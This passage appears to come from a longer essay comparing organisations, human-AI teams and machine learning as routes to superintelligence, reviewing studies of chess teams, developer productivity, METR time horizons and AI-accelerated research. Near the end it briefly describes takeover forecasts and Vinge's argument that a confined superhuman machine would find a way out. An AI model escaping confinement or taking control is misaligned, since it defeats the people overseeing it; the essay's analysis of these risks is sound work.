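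Size seems to affect what kind of work a team produces. In a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often produced work that displaced what came before. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so original people avoiding large teams does not fully explain it. The measure relies on citation patterns, a rough guide to originality, but the result fits the difference between the two columns of the table above.

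Companies also seem to get less from each additional person as they grow. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees rises. West blames bureaucracy. A large company can still make far more money in total than a small one, and profit is not the same as intelligence, but the finding counts against the idea that a company could become superintelligent by hiring more people. Companies could in principle last forever, but the average one lasts only 40 to 50 years. In the same research, cities did better. Their productivity rises faster than their population, and they can survive a hurricane or even a nuclear bomb.

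### Confusing power with intelligence

Kuipers writes that large companies such as Exxon negotiate with sovereign states as equals, and are more powerful than most of them. This does not show that such a company is more intelligent than any person in every domain, because money, legal rights and large numbers of workers also make an institution powerful. An army of 10,000, for example, will usually defeat a hundred soldiers even if the hundred have a better general.

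One can distinguish an institution's intellectual advantage from its ability to hire talent by comparing its work with what its best member could do alone, given plenty of time. An aircraft engineer working alone would probably never master all the specialities involved, so Boeing's advantage over her is partly intellectual. When a film studio hires a composer, the music is as good as the composer can make it, because the studio's budget pays for her talent without increasing it.

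The same confusion sometimes makes people less worried about AI. They argue that societies have lived with corporations for centuries and so can live with superintelligent machines. Arbital replies that a corporation has to deal with rivals, governments and trading partners whose people think as fast as its own staff. Success in controlling corporations is therefore weak evidence that people could control something that thinks much faster and better than they do.

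### An intelligence explosion in an organisation

Good's argument about machines that design better machines does not seem to depend on software. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Organisations also work on the tools they use to improve themselves. For example, the programmers who develop Eclipse, a program for writing software, use Eclipse to write it. It is therefore fair to ask why anyone should expect an intelligence explosion from AI but not from a company.

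One common answer is that each improvement in an organisation leads to too few others. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, the total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, and then progress stops. If each leads to 1.1 more, the 50th round alone brings 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and the numbers keep growing. On this view, the figure is below one for organisations and would be above one for a self-improving AI. But this only restates the disagreement in numbers, because nobody has measured the figure for companies, let alone for a future AI. The economy as a whole does grow exponentially, though only by a few per cent a year.

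A better answer is that organisations and AI developers can change different parts of their systems. An organisation can rewrite its procedures, but it cannot give its staff more working memory. If it needs a second engineer who understands a large program, it has to train her for about as long as the first. An AI developer can copy a trained system and change how it learns. Software can also run across a warehouse full of computers, while each member of a company has only one brain and has to explain the results to colleagues in words.

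An AI's developers can improve its software, whereas a company has no comparable access to its employees' brains. This difference remains even though, as defenders of organisations correctly point out, an AI cannot rebuild its own chips just by thinking about it.

Their other reply is that a modern organisation includes its computers as well as its people, so it can have every advantage an AI has. This is also true, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that institutions are an alternative to machines. A retailer that became superintelligent by installing superintelligent software would have got there by the machine route, and one that did so by hiring genetically enhanced staff would have got there by the human route.

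The members' fixed abilities are therefore the most important of Yudkowsky's objections, followed by their speed. Divided aims matter less because better management could reduce them, and separate AI systems might have conflicting aims too. A company with perfectly loyal employees and no unnecessary meetings would waste much less effort, but it would still be limited by the ability and speed of human brains.

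### How far better organisation could go

Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" only for groups much more capable than any that exist today. A commenter on the AISafety.info article sees no reason why a group organised cleverly enough could not become one, since the interactions of many people might imitate a single greater mind. Brains offer some support for this idea, because a suitable arrangement of neurons understands physics even though no single neuron does.

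People are a very slow substitute for neurons, however. Simulating the firing of every neuron in a brain takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to the 2008 roadmap. If all eight billion people did one operation per second without sleeping, they would need about four years to simulate one second of thought. Any practical collective would have to use what people are good at, thinking for themselves and exchanging the results. They can exchange results no faster than they can speak and read.

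Better organisation could still help groups make much better use of what their members already know. In Kasparov's game, a better way of weighing the advisers' arguments might have saved the draw. Prediction markets could help a company's managers find out that a project is late when only its engineers know. A government that reliably acted on the best advice available to it would be much more competent than any government now, but it would still be limited to ideas that somebody has and that others can recognise as good.

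The scientific community is a stronger candidate than any company because its members can build on ideas they could not have had alone. Einstein, for example, could use existing mathematics of curved space in general relativity instead of inventing it himself. Over centuries, the community has produced knowledge that no individual could have reached from scratch, and it keeps working as its members die. However, each new scientist still takes years to train, and decades may pass before somebody can take a difficult idea further. Research institutions can shorten some of those delays with better funding and communication, but they would have to hand more of the thinking to computers to speed up the thinking itself.

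## People working with computers and AI

Computers might let a group of people overcome the limits of human speed and memory. Researchers proposed this long before AI could do much, hoping that a person and a machine together would outdo either alone. Vinge later called this approach intelligence amplification, provided that people stay in charge of the thinking.

### From Ashby to Vinge

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could solve problems beyond any human intellect. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that tests found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200, so looking for a genius would not help much. He compared this search to breeding stronger slaves in Roman times to increase physical power, which the steam engine eventually multiplied. A workman in 1956 could control a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied about a tenth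 of a horsepower. Ashby reckoned that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million.

Ashby treated intelligence as selection. Any random process will eventually produce every possible idea, so the hard part is picking the right one. His amplifier splits the picking into two stages. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, a choice between two options, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Ashby's machine would work like the secretary. A person would specify what counts as a solution, such as an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and the machine would try arrangements until one fitted.

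Bits are a poor measure of intelligence, however, since looking up a plumber's number takes more bits than choosing a plumber but less thought. Random search is also far too slow for large problems. One of Ashby's examples is an equation of 13 symbols, each chosen from 50. There are about 10²² such strings, so a machine testing a billion a second would need nearly 400,000 years. Ashby discussed ways to shorten the search, but in his design the person states the goal and the machine does the rest, which is closer to AI than to Vinge's idea of amplification.

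In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs that he understood at a glance once they were finished. He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. If a computer had done that 85% instantly, he would have worked at most 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15% would have taken as long as before.

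Licklider thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, but that until then people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He suggested that this period might last 10, 15 or 500 years. He also described systems in which the remaining people do only what engineers have failed to automate. He called these "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as partnerships.

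In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their equipment, language and working methods. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect decides what to build.

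Engelbart recommended starting with the quickest gains and using them to make further ones. He would begin with tools for programmers, who could then write better tools. This is a feedback loop like the one in Good's argument, but with a person in it. Each cycle improves the equipment and methods but not the brain. Engelbart did not think that mattered much, because he doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness.

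Vinge continued this work in 1993 with a list of projects. Besides the chess teams and group software already mentioned, he proposed programs that would combine human intuition with a computer's ability to search for the best solution to a problem, decision software that would take guidance from its user as well as give advice, and tools for artists.

### Chess teams

Chess was the easiest of Vinge's projects to test, because games have results. Programs in 1993 could already beat almost all human players, and Vinge asked how a person might use such a program to play even better.

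In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a program. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this time they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggests that a program helps the weaker player more. It could not show whether a person using a program was stronger than a program alone, because neither man faced a program playing by itself.

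A 2005 online "freestyle" tournament was a better test, because players could enter with any combination of people and programs. By Kasparov's account, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who also used programs. Kasparov attributed this to the amateurs' skill in making their programs look deeply into the right positions. It was only one event, but it suggests that people could still add strength to programs eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion.

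That advantage later disappeared. No single match marks its end, and too few team tournaments followed to establish the year. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a person on such a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". Correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, provides similar evidence. Nearly all games between its top players now end in draws, so a player's own judgement rarely decides the result. However, this would also happen if chess is a draw when both sides play well.

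The person's contribution shrank because the programs improved. A player improves on the program's play by overruling it when it is wrong. As its mistakes become rarer and harder to see, the player has fewer chances to help and is more likely to replace a good move with a worse one.

### Experiments on people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and human-AI teams on many other tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports results in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. Teams did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23.

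The average conceals large differences:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work benefits because it combines inspiration with routine filling in of details, and people can leave the routine part to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI recommended a complete answer and the person made the final decision, so both did the same work.

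Most of those AI systems predated today's generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The gap between teams and the better partner looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Teams did somewhat better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as Licklider had recommended, though this is only a correlation.

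AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes came from studies that also measured the AI working alone, so most studies show that AI helps people but not whether the two together do better than the AI alone. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where a defender of amplification would expect teams to do best.

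### Software developers

Programming was Engelbart's first choice for augmentation, and it is now one of the best-studied cases. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they believed afterwards it had saved them 20% of their time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples and found that the range of plausible effects just includes zero. There is therefore firmer evidence that the developers misjudged their speed than that AI slowed them down.

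METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

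In METR's (2026) later survey, the typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but estimated that they produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

Company records cover longer periods than these trials. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, and the company was close to its target in the tenth month. Working extra days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

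By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise, so by that measure the code apparently got no worse. He and colleagues caution that developers chose how much AI to use, and that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit its use.

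Volunteers who write open-source software also seem to be checking less. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Licklider planned for people to judge the machine's work, but some developers now leave much of that to machines or don't do it at all.

### Are people with AI the superintelligent ones?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparing people with machines is a mistake. They think the important quality is power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always increased with tools. They write that modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological ones, although the two differ little biologically. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They expect that as AI improves, more and more jobs will consist of specifying what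 AI should do and keeping it under control.

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that machines play chess better than people, but attributes this to speed, which it says matters in relatively few real tasks. It predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

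Part of their case is true almost by definition. Anyone with access to an AI system can copy its answers, so a person with AI should never do worse than the AI alone, even if the person contributes nothing. In the experiments, people often did do worse than the AI alone, because they overruled it at the wrong times.

Power is different from intelligence, and people confuse the two when they call powerful corporations superintelligent. A person might control an AI system that does nearly all the thinking, so it still matters whether the person or the system is doing the intellectual work.

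*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan described in an interview a future in which chief executives could hand most or all big decisions to AI. The post argues that systems able to do this would hardly be "normal technology". *AI is not normal technology* adds that a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. An AI system can suggest the goal, carry out the work and check the result, whereas steam engines only multiplied workers' strength.

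Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having a person approve every decision usually fails, because the person either starts approving everything without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor. To control AI, they prefer audits, continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Those methods might keep people in charge of what AI is allowed to do, but they would not put people back in charge of the thinking, which amplification requires.

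Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, draw a related distinction between enhancing a person and giving her a tool. A calculator does the multiplication for its user without making her better at mathematics. Some philosophers reply that a device someone constantly relies on can be part of her mind. Even if they are right, one can still ask how much of the work the device does and how much the rest of her mind does.

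### The removal test

A practical way to find out is to compare the team's performance with that of each partner working alone on the same tasks. The machine should have whatever instructions and computing time suit it best. If the team does substantially better than either partner alone, it is still a case of intelligence amplification. If the machine alone does as well as the team, the machine is doing the thinking that matters, even if the person is nominally in charge.

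In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, participants sorted bird images by type and picked out fake hotel reviews, with advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. Participants for both tasks came from the same pool and used the same interface.

| | Bird images | Fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 90% | 69% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 81% | 55% |
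| Lost by removing the person | 17 points | None (a gain of 4) |
| Lost by removing the AI | 9 points | 14 points |

The bird team passes the test. The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 images, and its human partners must have corrected at least 17 of them for the team to reach 90% accuracy. The hotel review team fails, even though the AI made people much more accurate, because they changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. Both teams would count as successes for amplification if we compared them only with unaided people.

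The result also depends on how good the AI is. If a system were right 99% of the time, a perfect partner could add only one percentage point, and a partner who wrongly overruled it twice in 100 cases would make the team less accurate than the AI alone. The chess teams lost their advantage as chess programs improved, so a team has to repeat the test whenever it gets a better model.

For a whole job, the test has to include choosing what to work on. If a programmer tells an AI system which feature customers need, and the system could not have found that out, removing her loses something important even if she writes no code. Her signature alone does not count, because requiring a human to sign does not show who did the thinking. He and colleagues did not measure what their company's AI tools would have produced with nobody directing them, so the doubled output does not show whether its developers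 pass. The other half of the test, removing the AI, is also getting harder to run. In METR's second trial, one developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

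## Machine intelligence measured the same way

The measures used for a gene-edited child or a company also apply to an AI system working alone: the level it reaches, how soon a better version follows, whether each gain helps produce the next, how easily its owners can copy it, and what engineers still have to invent. Researchers have measured AI far more closely than the other routes to superintelligence, although much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell it.

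### What the strongest systems can do

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete a set of computing tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

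This does not mean that Opus 4.6 could do half of what a professional does in 12 hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people it times are new to each project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. AI systems also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

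METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Cotra, who works there, counted only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The margin of error on its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and others that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than ordinary people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benson-Tilsen wants people 7 SD above the mean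 to work on philosophy.

OpenAI has published estimates from its own researchers' work. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Work at OpenAI | Completed by agents on their own |
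|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. It adds that staff may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved, so the rise since March was not measured on a fixed test.

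An agent that succeeds half the time still needs somebody to check its work. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are 33 and 41 times as long. Reliability matters because most jobs have many steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it completes the job correctly about 11% of the time.

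Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real work from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the top two on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. So the strongest systems of late 2026 do not match people across the full range of intellectual work, and are neither AGI nor superintelligence.

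### How soon the next model arrives

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it ranked first on Epoch's index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

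Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company that released a new model every three months would release 100 in the 25 years it takes one generation of enhanced researchers to grow up.

The rate of improvement is more informative than the number of releases, because a new model may be only slightly better than the last. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2023 at 131 days, down from 165, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of about four months, or an eightfold increase in a year.

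Epoch's index gives a similar rate. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. That makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. But the agreement is partly built in, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had tested.

Independent analysts have checked METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

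Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the easier doublings cannot explain their recent progress.

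Naam's objection is more serious. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement on longer tasks, but agents still failed many of them. Agents seem to be getting better at difficult work faster than they are becoming reliable.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to help build better AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates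 the gain in productivity. Neither number measures how much faster the models improve.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below twofold in the private version and said a speedup of more than twofold was plausible. METR read both versions and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

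METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

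That judgement rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Either Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, or its earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

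METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration, but other spending could still have contributed.

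Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The true figure may be far lower, since METR's earlier trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their productivity. Because of the bottleneck Thorstad describes, even a real twelvefold gain could lead to only a twofold gain overall, if it applied to about 55% of the work and the other 45% went no faster.

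Doubling the pace of research would also not be enough for an explosion. If AI's contribution then stopped growing, progress would follow the old path at double speed. An explosion would require each new model to speed up research by more than the last one did, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment and had changed its mind several times as it received more information.

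### Copies, and the judgement they lack

AI does best on the copying measure. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian report. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices. A company that wants more agents needs computers and money, but doesn't have to raise or train anybody.

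Cotra suggests that copies could also take on projects too long for any single agent. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a year-long software project can usually be split into pieces that take a few weeks each. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete very large projects, with some planning and others doing the work. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

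Running more copies of an AI does not give it good judgement, for the same reason that hiring more people adds little to a company's best idea. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pre-training researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them was not at all sure this would last. The agents also need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

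Better judgement is therefore the main thing still to be invented. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for successful answers and adjusts it to produce more of them. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

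### Forecasts

METR's findings led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses the new forecasts, including one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table adds some older forecasts, and they predict very different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's data | Near-full automation of Anthropic's AI research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
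| AI Futures Project | An AI that can fully automate AI research | At least a 50% chance in 2027 |
| Thezvi | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | An AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |

The figure for the AI Futures Project comes from thezvi's statement that he disagrees with the group and puts the chance below half. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it will. An AI system could automate AI research without outperforming 90% of lawyers and therapists,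 so the institute's date should be later than the others even if everyone agreed about the pace of progress.

The estimates do not agree, and small differences in assumptions have large effects. Suppose the goal is an agent that is 80% reliable at a month's work, or about 170 hours. Getting there from Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI takes 9.3 doublings. Agents would reach the goal in late 2029 with a doubling every four months, but not until early 2036 with one a year. From the benchmark-based figure of nearly nine hours, a doubling every four months would get them there in early 2028.

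Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she had raised it to more than 100 hours. Naam calculates that the AI Futures Project's original scenario overestimated task lengths in real work by a factor of more than 100. This record is a reason to take early dates seriously but not to treat any of them as settled. A deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would delay them all.

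### What Vinge's head-start argument got wrong

Vinge thought the human route had a head start because he assumed that AI builders would first have to understand what people are. Machine learning made that understanding unnecessary. A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. Training software has it predict the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and changes the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can write and answer questions. Its engineers must be able to recognise a better answer, but they don't need to know how a person would find it.

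Vinge nearly anticipated this. He imagined researchers protesting afterwards that they had been "just tweaking some parameters", which describes modern training better than his head-start argument does.

The need for understanding now holds back the human route more than the machine route. Gene editing requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, implants require knowing which signals would help a brain think, and brain emulation requires knowing how each neuron behaves. The human route starts with a working mind, but nobody knows how to improve it very much.

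The argument also compares starting points and leaves out the rate of improvement. In 1993 an adult brain was far better than any computer at almost all intellectual work. The brain has hardly changed since, while developers now replace their best models several times a year.

Part of Vinge's argument still holds. Language models learned from text and code that people wrote, so their builders did start from what human minds had achieved, though they copied what those minds produced, not the minds themselves. METR was also told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously, which is still intelligence amplification in Vinge's sense.

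Vinge wrote in 1993 that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within 30 years, and it had not arrived by 2023. But his wider range, 2005 to 2030, still has four years left at the end of 2026. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, it will almost certainly come through machines, so Vinge would have been right about the date but would have misjudged which route was easier.

### If progress stalls

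Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 article in the French outlet Alliancy. The weak results on tasks that require judgement fit his view, but they don't show that the problem is permanent. LeCun expects other kinds of AI to succeed, so even if he is right about language models, a machine could still become superintelligent.

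Another argument is that the recent speed-up cannot last. Developers used to use little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, then quickly raised that share. Going from 1% to 50% is a fiftyfold increase, but after that the share can at most double. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the resulting gain may be a one-time effect, moving the older trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, but still suggests a median of three years to AGI. METR's November update shows no slowdown yet on tasks that a computer can check.

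A stall in AI progress would help the other routes only if it lasted long enough. The first strongly enhanced children could not turn 20 before 2047, so a pause of five or ten years would make no difference to the genetic route. Emulation would probably need even longer, although existing AI could keep tracing neurons during the pause.

Teams of people and computers would benefit immediately. AI agents would remain as useful as they are now, and people would have time to learn when to trust or overrule them. But people would supply the judgement because the machines could not, and human judgement would be no better than it is today.

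## The argument that people would be reluctant to build it

AI progress could also stop because developers who are able to build a superintelligent machine decide not to. The argument that they will refuse can be set out in numbered steps:

1. People will see superintelligent machines as dangerous.
2. People do not build what they see as dangerous.
3. Everyone able to build such a machine will share this view of it.
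4. So nobody will build one.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a short version of this argument in Paris in June 2023. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said, according to Fortune (2023). But LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people. He was arguing only that nobody would build an unsafe superintelligence, so developers could still build a safe one.

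Both versions assume that people will recognise the danger in time. LeCun added that any AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. Vinge had argued in 1993 that confining a superhuman machine would not work. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of their own time. If he is right, developers who discover the danger only after switching the machine on will be too late to contain it.

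### Reluctance as a defeater

Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. He therefore divides defeaters, the things that could stop them, into two kinds. A situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy. A motivational defeater is a lack of motivation, or a motive to do the opposite. The reluctance argument predicts a motivational defeater.

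Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where people do not want to create the machine, and active prevention, where some people stop others from creating it by legal, financial or military means. Disinclination has to extend to every capable developer, as in premise 3, but prevention only requires enough power over the willing ones. Someone who rejects premise 3 can therefore still expect governments to stop the machine, although Chalmers doubts that they could do so indefinitely.

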